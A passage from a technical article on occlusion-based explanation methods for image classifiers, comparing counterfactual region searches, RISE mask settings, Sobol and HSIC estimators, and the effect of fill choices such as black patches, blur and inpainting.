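3. Restore the hidden regions one at a time, starting with the lowest ranked. If the label stays changed, leave the region visible. If the original label returns, hide the region again.
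4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass restores nothing.

Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, D and the label changes once A, B and C are hidden. Restoring C brings the old label back, so C stays hidden. Restoring B makes no difference, so B stays visible. Restoring A brings the old label back, so A stays hidden too. The result is a necessary region, A and C, from which no single part can be dropped. Dropping several parts at once might still work, because classifiers don't always respond consistently as more of an image appears. A different ranking might also lead to a smaller region.

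*Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (Vermeire and Martens, 2020) presents SEDC, an algorithm that searches for such regions without making a map first. SEDC hides each segment of the image on its own. If no single segment changes the label, it takes the one whose removal lowers the score most and tries hiding each other segment along with it. It keeps expanding whichever set found so far lowers the score most, until the label changes. For a photograph of a chihuahua divided into 37 segments, hiding two segments near the nose changed the label to "French bulldog". Finding such a pair takes at least 37 + 36 = 73 runs of the classifier.

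A region is irreducible if hiding any smaller part of it leaves the label unchanged, which can be checked by testing every subset. When this was done for the regions found in 100 photographs of cats, 96 were irreducible, two contained a smaller region that also changed the label, and the check ran out of time on the other two. One of those two had 23 segments and therefore more than 8 million subsets, so restoring segments one by one is the practical choice for large regions.

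On the same photographs, Vermeire and Martens hid LIME's top segments, as many as SEDC had needed to change the label for each image. The label changed in 48.7% of cases. It changed in 61.9% of cases with SHAP, a related method that estimates each segment's average contribution across combinations of other segments. The comparison favours SEDC, which had chosen the number of segments by searching for a label change, and one or two more segments might have been enough for LIME and SHAP. Still, the results show that the label does not necessarily depend on the top few regions of a map.

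Rankings and step-by-step searches also fail on different images. When evidence is redundant, as in min(1, A + B), the first step of SEDC cannot tell A and B from an irrelevant region. A random-mask map ranks both at the top, so hiding regions in that order causes the flip after two steps. But SEDC measures the remaining segments again after each removal, so unlike a ranking fixed in advance, it can detect that a segment matters only once another is gone.

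A flip also depends on which class replaces the current one. Vermeire and Martens wrote a second version of the search, which hides the segments whose removal most raises the score of a chosen class relative to the current one. They used it to find which segments kept 2,121 misclassified photographs from getting the correct label. The search reached the correct label for 86% of them within 15 seconds per image. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse that also showed a desk or desktop computer, which the network had given as the label. In one, the label was still not "mouse" after everything except the mouse had been hidden. *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) runs a similar search, for example to find the regions that turn "goose" into "coot", and uses the results to train the classifier further.

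### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of drawing masks at random, a program can adjust a single mask until it has the desired effect. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest area whose removal destroys the score. With mask values mᵢ from 0 (blurred) to 1 (visible), they minimised

λ · Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ) + S(x masked by m)

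The first term penalizes each hidden pixel, with a weight set by λ. Gradient descent improves the mask over 300 steps. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so the method requires access to the network's gradients, even though the paper's title includes the words "black boxes". Reversing the objective gives a small area that preserves the score when everything else is blurred.

The plain form of this procedure found masks that fooled the network. One added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. Another left a pole uncovered and added sharp shapes to the sky. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring mask values, and shifted the mask by a few random pixels at each step. RISE also uses coarse, smooth, shifted masks, but it needs them less because it averages thousands of masks that aren't tuned to lower the score.

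The penalties made the mask depend on how heavily each one was weighted. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, pointed out that score, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks made with different settings. They instead fixed the area. For each of six areas from 5% to 80% of the image, they searched for the smooth mask that gave the highest score with the rest blurred, then reported the smallest area that matched the full image's score. In one picture, a mask that kept about 15% of the image scored higher than the full image.

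The mask that Fong and colleagues find is better read as an upper limit on how much of the image is needed, given the blur, than as the minimum. They conclude that no smaller mask could do as well, but gradient descent may not find the best mask of each size, and they did not try areas between the six. The search also takes a lot of computation, at 1,600 steps for each area.

### Searches and learned rankings in 2026

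Recent search methods again use whole regions and only forward runs. The usual greedy search starts from an empty image, tries revealing each region, keeps the one that raises the score most and repeats with the rest. The number of runs grows with the square of the number of regions. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 4,100 runs for an image divided into 64 regions. A greedy search can also start badly. If two regions affect the score only in combination, as in A × B, revealing either one alone has no effect, so the first choice is arbitrary.

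Gu and colleagues propose two ways to choose better starting regions. CoPAIR merges the regions into larger blocks, tests each block, and then tests pairs of the strongest ones. TRACE draws random sets of a fixed number of regions, k. It keeps the highest-scoring sets, makes their regions more likely to be drawn in the next round, and finally returns the best set found. A greedy search then ranks the remaining regions.

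On ResNet-101 and correctly classified photographs, starting from TRACE raised the insertion score from 0.841 to 0.848. This score is higher when the first-ranked regions quickly restore the class score. Starting from TRACE also cut the number of runs from about 4,080 to 3,730. However, the deletion score, for which lower is better, rose from 0.130 to 0.142. On a convolutional version of CLIP, insertion improved from 0.668 to 0.685 while deletion worsened from 0.046 to 0.072. Deletion probably worsened because TRACE, as Gu and colleagues ran it, judged sets of regions only by the score they produced on their own. This is a search for regions that are sufficient for the class, and hiding them may leave other evidence for it in the image. Scoring sets by what happens when they are hidden would suit a search for a flip better, and Gu and colleagues' formula also allows this. The user still has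 to choose k beforehand.

For very large images, Danese and colleagues search hierarchically, hiding each square of a 4 × 4 grid in turn, dividing the squares with the largest effects into quarters and repeating. They then use random masks to rank the remaining regions. On artificial images with one target, the number of runs rose only from 168 at 256 pixels a side to about 200 at 8,192 pixels. On microscope slides of more than a billion pixels, the median was 176 runs. The saving depends on the evidence being concentrated in a few places. Danese and colleagues acknowledge that the search may also miss redundant regions.

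*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network, the explainer, to produce an importance map from an image and a class. During training, the program hides and restores regions in the map's order of importance, runs the classifier on the resulting images and adjusts the explainer to improve the deletion and insertion scores. Sorting regions by importance has no useful gradient, so the method uses a soft version in which a region can belong partly to several ranks.

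Once trained, the explainer takes 0.016 seconds per image on a ViT-B/16 classifier, close to Grad-CAM's 0.014 seconds. Its insertion score was 0.611, compared with 0.498 for Grad-CAM and 0.638 for a slower method that removes random sets of tokens. Three further training steps on the image being explained raised the explainer's score to 0.649 and its time to 0.55 seconds. These scores call for some caution because the explainer is trained on the same measures used to evaluate it, though Schinagl and colleagues also report gains on other measures. Each new classifier requires a new explainer, access to gradients and suitable training images. The explainer's map is a prediction of what occlusion would show, so establishing that hiding a region flips the label still requires hiding it and running the classifier.

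### Access, cost and the fill

The methods differ most in what they require from the classifier.

| Method | Classifier runs per image | Gradients needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, 64-pixel square | 442 | No |
| RISE | 4,000–8,000 | No |
| LIME | 1,000 | No |
| Optimised mask of Fong and Vedaldi | 300, each with a backward pass | Yes |
| Fixed-area mask of Fong and colleagues | 1,600 per area, each with a backward pass | Yes |
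| Greedy search over 64 regions | About 4,100 | No |
| Trained explainer of Schinagl and colleagues | None after training | For training |

RISE needs only a number that changes when the image changes, so it works on any architecture and on models that don't classify. Petsiuk and colleagues applied it to a captioning network, using the probability of the next word as the score. For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage".

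Masking a region cannot separate the effect of removing its content from the effect of the fill that replaces it. If blacking out a region lowers the score by 3, the lost content may account for the whole drop, or it may account for 1 and the black patch for the other 2, which would be an instance of missingness bias. The fill can also hide an effect. Vermeire and Martens warn that painting a segment black may change little in a picture where black is already prominent or meaningful. Drawing more masks reduces sampling error but does not separate the two effects, because every mask uses the same fill.

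## Choosing mask size, share of image kept and number of masks

RISE's usual settings are a 7 × 7 grid, a keep probability of 1/2, and 4,000 or 8,000 masks. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses similar settings, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid, to study classifiers that detect factory defects. Each setting affects which evidence a map can show, and no single choice suits every image.

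### Mask size

A 7 × 7 grid on a 224-pixel image has cells 32 pixels wide. Suppose the classifier relies on an eye only 10 pixels wide. Hiding the cell that contains the eye removes the evidence, so the map peaks in the right place, but the peak is much wider than the eye. Because RISE shifts the grid at random, a point t pixels to the side of the eye falls in the same cell as the eye with probability 1 − t/32. The peak therefore fades over about 32 pixels on each side, and blending between cells widens it further, so the map can't distinguish the eye from the eyebrow.

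Suppose the classifier needs to see a whole head 96 pixels wide. The head covers at least nine cells, and a mask leaves nine given cells visible with probability 1/512, or in about 16 of 8,000 masks. On a 14 × 14 grid, the head covers at least 36 cells, and practically no mask shows all of it. So smaller cells give a sharper map only if the classifier can also use parts of the head.

Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, calls the loss of evidence at cell borders "feature slicing". Sakowicz drew irregular cells by hand on a photograph of several goldfish, giving each fish its own cell. After Sakowicz split the highest-scoring fish's cell in two, a different fish scored highest. RISE's random shifts reduce this effect because the borders fall in different places from mask to mask.

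Sakowicz also compared grid sizes on 200 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50, 4,000 masks and a keep probability of 1/2. Going from 4 × 4 to 9 × 9 cells improved the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.093 and the insertion score from 0.628 to 0.661. The highest point of the map fell inside a box drawn around the object in 86% of cases, up from 71%. But the insertion score varied almost twice as much between repeated runs on the finer grid. Sakowicz found that grids with more than 12 cells per side produced noisy maps with 10,000 masks or fewer.

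Petsiuk and colleagues report that their maps are sometimes noisy, especially when the objects in a picture differ in size. No single grid fits all the objects in such a picture. One remedy is to use masks at several scales, for example half from a 5 × 5 grid and half from an 11 × 11 grid, and to make a separate map for each scale. Each map is then noisier because it uses fewer masks.

Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, tried grids from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 on two photographs of dogs. Finer grids gave more distinct peaks on individual dogs in both photographs, but made repeated runs agree better on one and worse on the other. The three researchers found no sign of a link between grid size and object size, so object size alone isn't enough to choose a grid.

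### Regions that follow the image

Square cells cut across objects wherever the grid falls. Sakowicz replaced them with Voronoi cells, each of which contains all the points closest to one randomly placed seed. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, this improved ResNet-50's deletion score from 0.099 to 0.092 and its insertion score from 0.658 to 0.666, but the highest point fell inside the box slightly less often. These gains are small compared with the unexplained difference between the insertion score of 0.658 in Sakowicz's run of standard RISE and the 0.727 that Petsiuk and colleagues had published for the same settings.

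Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, use regions that follow the image and, unlike LIME's superpixels, can be subdivided. Their program starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

until one region covers the whole image. The record of merges forms a tree, which the method then follows from the top down, splitting regions that contribute most to the score. When region T splits into T₁ and T₂, with a set Q of other regions visible, the credit for T₁ is

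½ · [S(Q ∪ T₁) − S(Q)] + ½ · [S(Q ∪ T₁ ∪ T₂) − S(Q ∪ T₂)]

This averages the effect of T₁ with its neighbour hidden and with it visible. Each split takes two runs of the classifier but leads to four calculations at the next level, so expanding five full levels takes 682 runs (2 + 8 + 32 + 128 + 512) and yields only 32 regions. The position of the first few cuts therefore matters a lot.

Rashid and colleagues compared these regions with rectangles that the same procedure halves repeatedly. They tested both on a ResNet-50, two vision transformers, an object detector, a model of facial attributes, a defect detector and an artificial model. On average, the regions that followed the image did better on all four quality measures, and 100 runs were often enough to beat other methods. On ResNet-50, the rectangles had a slightly better insertion score but a worse deletion score.

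Two of the four measures reward overlap with the object's outline, and colour-based regions tend to match that outline whatever the classifier uses. When Rashid and colleagues removed colour from the merging rule, the best overlap with the object fell by 24%. In the test on the artificial model, the score is the visible share of the object's pixels, so the evidence has the object's outline by construction. They call this test fully unbiased because the evidence is known exactly, but a classifier that uses a patch of fur or a strip of background might favour these regions less. In a separate study, 20 participants ranked the new maps first in 51% of cases and Grad-CAM's first in 33%, but these rankings measure how helpful the maps seem, not how faithful they are.

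### Keep probability

The keep probability p determines which kind of evidence stands out. Suppose the score is 1 when k particular cells are all visible and 0 otherwise. If one of these cells is visible, the score is 1 only when the other k − 1 are visible too, which has probability p^(k−1). If the cell is hidden, the score is always 0. The average contribution of the cell is therefore

D = p^(k−1)

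Now suppose any one of the k cells is enough. With the cell visible, the score is always 1. With it hidden, the score is 0 only if the other k − 1 are hidden as well, so its mean is 1 − (1 − p)^(k−1). The average contribution is then

D = (1 − p)^(k−1)

For five cells, the two formulas give:

| Keep probability | All five needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.0016 | 0.41 |
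| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.0016 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.0001 |

When the share of the image kept, p, is 0.5, cells that the classifier needs together and redundant cells look the same on the map, as in the earlier toy models, and both are faint. At p = 0.8, the map shows the cells needed together and barely shows the redundant ones, while at p = 0.2 it does the opposite. As p approaches 1, the test amounts to hiding one region of the full image, and as p approaches 0, to showing one region alone. Running the test at both 0.2 and 0.8 therefore reveals more than using twice as many masks at 0.5.

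Redundancy explains one of RISE's failures. Brunke and colleagues ran RISE three times on a photograph of several goldfish, using 32,768 new masks each time. The three maps differed at p = 0.5 but agreed at p = 0.1. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish is almost always visible when half the image is, so the score hardly changes from mask to mask. If there were ten fish, each in its own cell and each enough for the label, D would be 0.002 at p = 0.5 and 0.39 at p = 0.1.

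A test on text gave a similar result. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) ranked the words of film reviews by their effect on a classifier that judged whether each review was positive. Masks that hid half the words had a word-deletion score of 0.662 (lower is better), compared with 0.531 for removing one word at a time and 0.527 for masks that hid far fewer than half the words. Fel and colleagues explain that hiding half a review often removes the critical words.

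Sakowicz recommends keeping 20–50% of the image visible. One reason is that raw RISE maps lose contrast when p is high. The overall mean score is p times the mean with a pixel visible plus (1 − p) times the mean with it hidden, so a relevant pixel exceeds an irrelevant one by only

(mean with the pixel visible) − (overall mean) = (1 − p) · D

At p = 0.9 the contrast, (1 − p) · D, is a tenth of D. In a toy picture with a dog, a cat and an empty area, Sakowicz found it increasingly hard to tell the empty area from the dog as p rose. Adding masks reduces the noise but doesn't change the contrast, although Sakowicz expects the problem to fade with more masks. Subtracting the mean with the pixel hidden recovers the full D, so high p is still usable as long as the map isn't left raw.

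A second problem at high p comes from using probabilities as scores. In one map for a bull mastiff, the dog's eyes and snout had the lowest values. Sakowicz found that these features also raised the scores of other short-faced breeds such as the pug, which lowered the probability of "bull mastiff". The map then gives higher values to features that distinguish the class from similar ones, even if they aren't enough to identify the animal. Using the logit removes this competition between classes.

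A classifier may also be able to use a larger share of the image than p, because RISE's blended masks dim many pixels without hiding them. When Sakowicz dimmed 50 photographs to 40% of their brightness, the correct class still ranked first in about 90% of cases. Setting p to 0.5 with heavily blended masks may therefore have an effect closer to that of a higher keep probability.

### Number of masks

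With N masks, about Np runs show a given pixel and N(1 − p) hide it. If the scores in each group have standard deviation σ, the variance of the difference between the two means is

σ²/(Np) + σ²/(N(1 − p)) = σ²/(N · p(1 − p))

so the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is

σ / √(N · p(1 − p))

For σ = 0.2 and p = 0.5, the error is 0.0063 with 4,000 masks and 0.0045 with 8,000. Halving the error takes four times as many masks. The formula assumes that each pixel is either fully visible or fully hidden. Blended masks vary less from run to run, so a pixel's contribution is somewhat harder to estimate.

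Adding masks is an inefficient way to make up for a poorly chosen keep probability. In the table above, redundant evidence has a D of 0.0016 at p = 0.8. With σ = 0.2, it would take about 390,000 masks to reduce the standard error to half that value. At p = 0.2 the same evidence has a D of 0.41, and a few hundred masks are enough to detect it.

RISE's formula is another source of noise. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 whatever the mask hides, so the correct map is flat. Among 8,000 masks with p = 0.5, one pixel may be visible 4,045 times and another 3,955 times, which is typical variation. For each pixel, RISE adds up the scores from the masks that leave it visible and divides by the expected number of such masks, 4,000, so the two pixels get 0.910 and 0.890. A colour scale stretched between the lowest and highest values turns these differences into a pattern of blobs.

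Subtracting the mean score s̄ from every run before adding up the masks removes most of this noise:

map = (1/(Np)) · Σₙ (Sₙ − s̄) · M⁽ⁿ⁾

For an irrelevant pixel, the variation around the map's overall level falls from √((σ² + μ²)(1 − p)/(pN)) to σ · √((1 − p)/(pN)), where μ is the mean score. With μ = 0.6, σ = 0.2, p = 0.5 and 8,000 masks, it drops from 0.0071 to 0.0022, while the contrast between relevant and irrelevant pixels stays the same. Raw RISE would need ten times as many masks to match this. The correction needs a running sum of the masks but no extra classifier runs. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of times it was visible has much the same effect.

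Experiments with different numbers of masks broadly fit these formulas. *GeoXplain* (2026) applies RISE to weather-forecasting models and compares maps from independent sets of masks. Over nine cases, the average correlation between maps rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. If the variance of the noise is proportional to 1/N, a correlation of 0.68 at 1,024 masks implies about 0.06 at 32, which matches the measured value, and about 0.89 at 4,000.

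Maps for image classifiers can take longer to settle. Fel and colleagues compared RISE maps of 500 ImageNet photographs made from fewer runs with maps made from 10,000. The rank correlation averaged 0.65 after 1,000 runs and only 0.73 after 7,000. The maps for some images may settle early while others remain noisy even at 10,000 runs.

Brunke and colleagues also found that the stability of the maps differed greatly between images. Only 389 of 1,000 photographs passed their test, which required the maps from three sets of 32,768 masks to agree. They set the largest acceptable distance between maps at the most common distance in their sample, which was somewhat arbitrary and made many failures likely. The test also did not account for the strength of contrast in each map. The result is therefore better evidence that stability varies between images than that RISE fails on 61% of them.

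Average scores can hide this instability. Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion score of 0.1076 for ResNet-50, with a standard deviation of 0.0005 over three runs on the whole ImageNet validation set. In Sakowicz's test with 4,000 masks, the standard deviation of the deletion score across repeated maps was higher, at 0.0175, because errors on single images no longer cancelled out. The scores also level off before the maps stabilise. For photographs with one object, increasing the number of masks from 1,000 to 4,000 raised Sakowicz's insertion score only from 0.661 to 0.670. A thousand masks may be enough to find the strongest region, but not to rank the weaker ones.

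### More efficient sampling

Masks that hide the entire image carry no information, and on a 4 × 4 grid with p = 0.125, about 12% of masks do this. Sakowicz redraws such masks, which makes maps converge faster at these extreme settings but makes little difference for a 7 × 7 grid at p = 0.5. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) suggests stratified sampling, which spreads the masks evenly over the possible patterns. At p = 0.5, a simple way to even out coverage is to run each mask and its opposite, so that every pixel is visible exactly half the time.

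Fel and colleagues use Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variance of the score comes from each cell. The first-order index covers the effect of a cell by itself, and the total index adds all its interactions with other cells:

first-order index = Var(E[S | Mᵢ]) / Var(S)

total index = E[Var(S | all cells except i)] / Var(S)

If a classifier needs five cells together and p = 0.5, each cell has a first-order index of 0.03 but a total index of 0.52, so joint evidence is much easier to see with the total index. But the total index is also 0.52 when any one of the five cells is enough, so it can't distinguish joint from redundant evidence at p = 0.5.

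To estimate the total index, the program draws two sets of N masks, A and B. For each cell, it copies A, replaces only that cell's values with those from B, and measures how much the scores change. With N = 32 and an 11 × 11 grid, this takes 32 × (121 + 2) = 3,936 runs. The masks come from a sequence designed to cover the range of possible masks evenly, and they can dim cells by any amount. After 7,000 runs on a 7 × 7 grid, the rank correlation with the 10,000-run map was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for RISE. Fel and colleagues used RISE's usual normalisation, so subtracting the mean score might have closed part of the gap.

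On ResNet-50V2, the total index had a deletion score of 0.121, compared with 0.170 for the first-order index and 0.127 for RISE with 8,000 runs. With only about 2,000 runs, the total index reached 0.123. The total index has no sign, so a cell that lowers the class score looks as important as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues also tested a version that takes the sign from the effect of hiding each cell alone. That sign is least reliable when several cells carry the same evidence.

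Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, reduce the number of runs further with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. For each cell, their method compares all pairs of runs and measures whether pairs in which the cell has the same state also tend to have similar scores. The estimate is

HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (N − 1)²

where K records which pairs agree on the cell, L records how similar their scores are, and H subtracts the averages. With a suitable choice of similarity measures, the true value is zero only if the score is independent of the cell.

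On a 7 × 7 grid with 1,536 runs, HSIC had a deletion score of 0.105 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.114 for RISE. HSIC also took about a fifth of the time. RISE had the better insertion score, 0.554 to 0.481, which Novello and colleagues attribute to its more diffuse maps restoring secondary evidence sooner. The choice between them depends partly on whether the user wants a sharp peak or a broader ranking.

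Measuring HSIC for single cells doesn't solve the problem of joint evidence. If the score can only be 0 or 1, HSIC ranks cells by the size of D, as a mean-subtracted random-mask map does. Novello and colleagues therefore also measure pairs of cells and subtract what each cell contributes alone. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single cell, near the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. They chose this picture because it showed a clear interaction, and not all images do.

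*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) adapts RISE to show which parts of an image make a network treat it as similar to another image. The method keeps only the masks with the highest and lowest results, then adds one group and subtracts the other. Using both groups averages out more noise than using one, and the subtraction cancels much of the effect of uneven mask coverage. The evidence is mainly a visual comparison of maps, and the method still has to run the network on the masks it later discards.

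### Repeating the test

To check a map for sampling error without running the classifier again, a user can split the masks into two random halves and make a mean-subtracted map from each. Half the difference between the two maps shows the typical error of their average. A region that stands out in only one of the two maps is probably noise.

New random seeds can't reveal a problem that comes from the cells themselves. If every run uses cells that are too small to show a whole head, all the maps may miss it in the same way. The check therefore needs a second mask size:

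1. Make two maps with different seeds, using the same grid and keep probability.
2. Make two more on a clearly different grid, such as 11 × 11 instead of 7 × 7.
3. Compare the strongest regions, allowing for the wider peaks of the coarser grid.
4. Distrust any region that does not recur across both seeds and both grids.

A region that recurs across seeds but on only one grid may be real evidence that fits that cell size better, but it needs a direct test before anyone relies on it. Changing the keep probability, p, is a separate comparison. A region that is stable at p = 0.2 but disappears at p = 0.8 may be redundant evidence, as the table of five cells shows, so disappearing is not a reason to discard it.

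## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

Repeating an occlusion test with new seeds and grids cannot reveal an error caused by the fill, the values that replace the hidden pixels. A convolutional network needs a number at every pixel, so hidden pixels must be replaced rather than deleted, and the fill becomes part of the image. For example, a black square on a lawn adds a dark object with four sharp edges. An image with several such squares is out-of-distribution (unlike the images in the training data), and its score may change for reasons unrelated to the grass underneath.

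Missingness bias, the shift in predictions caused by the look of the masked area itself, can cause a flip or prevent one. If someone paints over a dog in grey, following its outline, the classifier may still recognise the silhouette. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) warn in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that such outlines distort estimates of how much a model relies on the object.

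A network's filters respond where the picture meets a black fill, even though black is popular partly because zeros seem neutral. When Balasubramanian and Feizi replaced a central square with zeros, they found strong activations along its top edge after the first block of a ResNet-50.

### Black patches and crossword puzzles

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the bias on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. They divided each photograph into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and removed more and more of them, either at random or in order of salience. They painted the patches black for the ResNet and deleted the corresponding tokens for the transformer, which is possible because its attention layers accept any number of tokens.

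When half of each photograph was blacked out at random, the ResNet's labels were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's labels stayed spread roughly evenly over the classes. The loss of important content is unlikely to explain the ResNet's behavior, because its labels also changed quickly when the least salient patches were blacked out first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the ResNet's new labels were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones, whereas the transformer's new labels were still related.

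Balasubramanian and Feizi found that blacking out random patches reduced ResNet-50's accuracy faster than blacking out the most salient patches first. They explain that salient patches are often adjacent and merge into one blob, while scattered patches look like a crossword grid. A mask can therefore hide less evidence yet reduce accuracy more. The bias was weaker in Jain and colleagues' tests when the patches were very large. RISE's cells are larger than 16 pixels and have soft edges, which may help, but these experiments used sharp-edged patches and so didn't test the effect of soft edges.

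To see how the bias affects attribution maps, Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, including black, white and pure red, and compared the top-ranked patches for all 28 pairs of colours. ResNet-50's maps agreed barely more than random maps would. The transformer's maps agreed perfectly only because deleting tokens involves no colour, so their agreement is not evidence that they are correct.

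Next they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many labels stayed the same. They compared four rankings: the network's own LIME map, a map from the same architecture trained with another seed, a map from the other architecture, and a random ranking. On the transformer, its own map flipped labels fastest, followed by the map from the same architecture with another seed. On ResNet-50, all four rankings flipped labels at about the same rate. The ResNet's maps may still have been better than random ones, because the test also used black patches, which flip labels almost wherever they are and could have hidden the difference.

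The bias also appears when whole objects are hidden. Jain and colleagues hid the people in 21,634 photographs and found that predictions for other objects changed more for the ResNet than for the transformer.

### Colour, blur, noise and removal

Each fill leaves some information in the image and adds something of its own.

| Fill | What it leaves in | What it adds | Networks that suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
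| Constant colour | Outline of the hidden region | Flat patch with sharp edges | Transformers; networks trained on masked images |
| Blur | Rough colours and shapes | Out-of-focus area | Convolutional networks, with some bias |
| Noise | Outline | Grain | Networks trained on noisy masks |
| Inpainting | Whatever the surroundings imply | New content, sometimes a new object | Any, if the result is realistic |
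| Patch removal | Positions of the remaining patches | No pixels, but an unusually small set of tokens | Transformers |

Balasubramanian and Feizi found that filling the hidden pixels with grey, set to the average colour of ImageNet, did less damage than filling them with black. But Jain and colleagues saw much the same pattern with black, the average colour, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Changing the colour may weaken the bias but doesn't remove it.

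A colour can also fail by being too similar to what it replaces. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, test LIME on a photograph labelled "band-aid" with eight colour fills, including black, the region's own mean colour and the median colour along the image border. LIME did not rank the band-aid first with any of them. They infer from a gradient map that the band-aid did influence the network. This is only one photograph, and the example uses one attribution method to judge another.

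Blur caused less bias in ResNet-50 than the colour fills did, but it does not fully remove the content. Jain and colleagues could still roughly guess the labels of photographs that they had blurred completely. A classifier that recognises lemons as yellow ovals would score a blurred lemon almost as highly as a sharp one, so the map would miss the lemon. Adding weak noise has the same drawback. Replacing the pixels with noise removes the content, but the grain is itself unusual.

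Vision transformers tolerate masking better than convolutional networks do. Balasubramanian and Feizi cite earlier tests in which transformers kept up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet with 80% of the image randomly blacked out. When Jain and colleagues painted image patches black, ViT-S was much less biased than ResNet-50, and deleting the tokens instead reduced its bias further. Deletion can still leave some missingness bias, because the remaining tokens keep their positions and the network can use the shape of the gap, although *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) describes token deletion as free of this bias. Deletion also works only on whole tokens, so if a mask covers part of a token, Jain and colleagues delete all of it, and the transformer loses slightly more of the image than the mask covers.

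Convolutional networks can't drop patches, but Balasubramanian and Feizi's layer masking approximates doing so. Before each convolution, it fills a narrow strip inside the hidden area with the average of the neighbouring visible values to avoid a sudden edge. It passes an updated mask to the next layer along with the activations, and at the end it averages the feature maps over only the visible positions. With half of the 16-pixel patches removed, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy without retraining. The method requires changes to every layer, so it can't be used on a model that is accessible only through a web service.

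### Filling the gap with plausible content

Instead of a flat patch, a generative model can paint something that fits the surroundings. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the classifier's output for a partly hidden image as an average over plausible fills:

P(c | visible part) = E[P(c | visible part, fill)]

where the fills come from a generator that has been given the visible part. If a lawn surrounds the hidden region, most fills will be grass.

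Filling the hidden pixels with a generator changes what the test measures. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs only by the snout. If the snout is hidden, the generator may well paint another one, as Balasubramanian and Feizi point out, because the rest of the dog implies it, and the score barely changes. Hiding the body doesn't change the score either, because the real snout is still visible. Neither region appears important, although the classifier uses only the snout. The result correctly shows that the snout adds little to what the rest of the picture implies, but the user wanted to know which region the classifier uses.

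Chang and colleagues' method, FIDO, searches for a small region that keeps the class score high when a generator fills in the rest of the image. It draws random masks on a 56 × 56 grid and uses gradients to adjust each cell's probability of staying visible. This takes about a minute per image.

They compared six fills on ResNet and the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. For each map they drew a box around the highlighted region, enlarged the contents to full size and computed

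log(share of the image in the box) − log(probability of the class for the enlarged crop)

with the share set to at least 5%. Lower is better, since a good map finds a small box that the classifier still labels confidently. Mean colour scored 0.836, blur 0.766, random colours 0.728 and the average of nearby pixels 0.543. Of the two neural generators, the weaker scored 0.433 and the stronger −0.021. The crop contains no fill, so the measure does not directly favour the generators. But a box around the central half of the image, a trivial control that ignores the classifier, scored 0.414. Only the strongest generator beat it.

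Maps made with the strongest generator matched human-drawn boxes less well than maps made with any other fill. This does not necessarily mean its maps are worse. For a photograph of a tench, the map highlighted part of the net around the fish. Chang and colleagues suggest that the classifier was using the net, but they did not check this separately. They acknowledge that their method can be no better than its generator.

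Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added inpainting to three attribution methods and reported better accuracy for all three. Lindl and colleagues describe the inpainting version of LIME as only on a par with ordinary LIME on the crop measure, and built their own version with a newer generator, LaMa. To measure realism, they compared the internal activations of InceptionV3, the classifier they were explaining, on masked and real photographs. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for LIME's flat patches and 56.5 for DeepFill, the older generator that Agarwal and Nguyen had used. A poor inpainter can therefore produce less realistic images than flat colour does.

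A good inpainter can restore the object that the mask was meant to hide. In a photograph of three rose hips, the mask left a few pixels of the fruit uncovered along its border, and LaMa used them to paint the rose hips back in. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips from the inpainted image, and the classifier's confidence dropped sharply.

Widening the masks also hides parts of neighbouring regions, so a wider mask is not always better. On the crop measure over 100 photographs, LaMa averaged −1.816 with masks widened by 3 pixels and −1.692 with 8, compared with −1.625 for ordinary LIME. These gaps are small compared with the variation between photographs, since the middle half of the scores spanned more than a point for every method. LIME's rankings were slightly more consistent from run to run. Lindl and colleagues suspect this is because LaMa's fill for one region depends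 on which other regions are hidden. An explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 with flat colour.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

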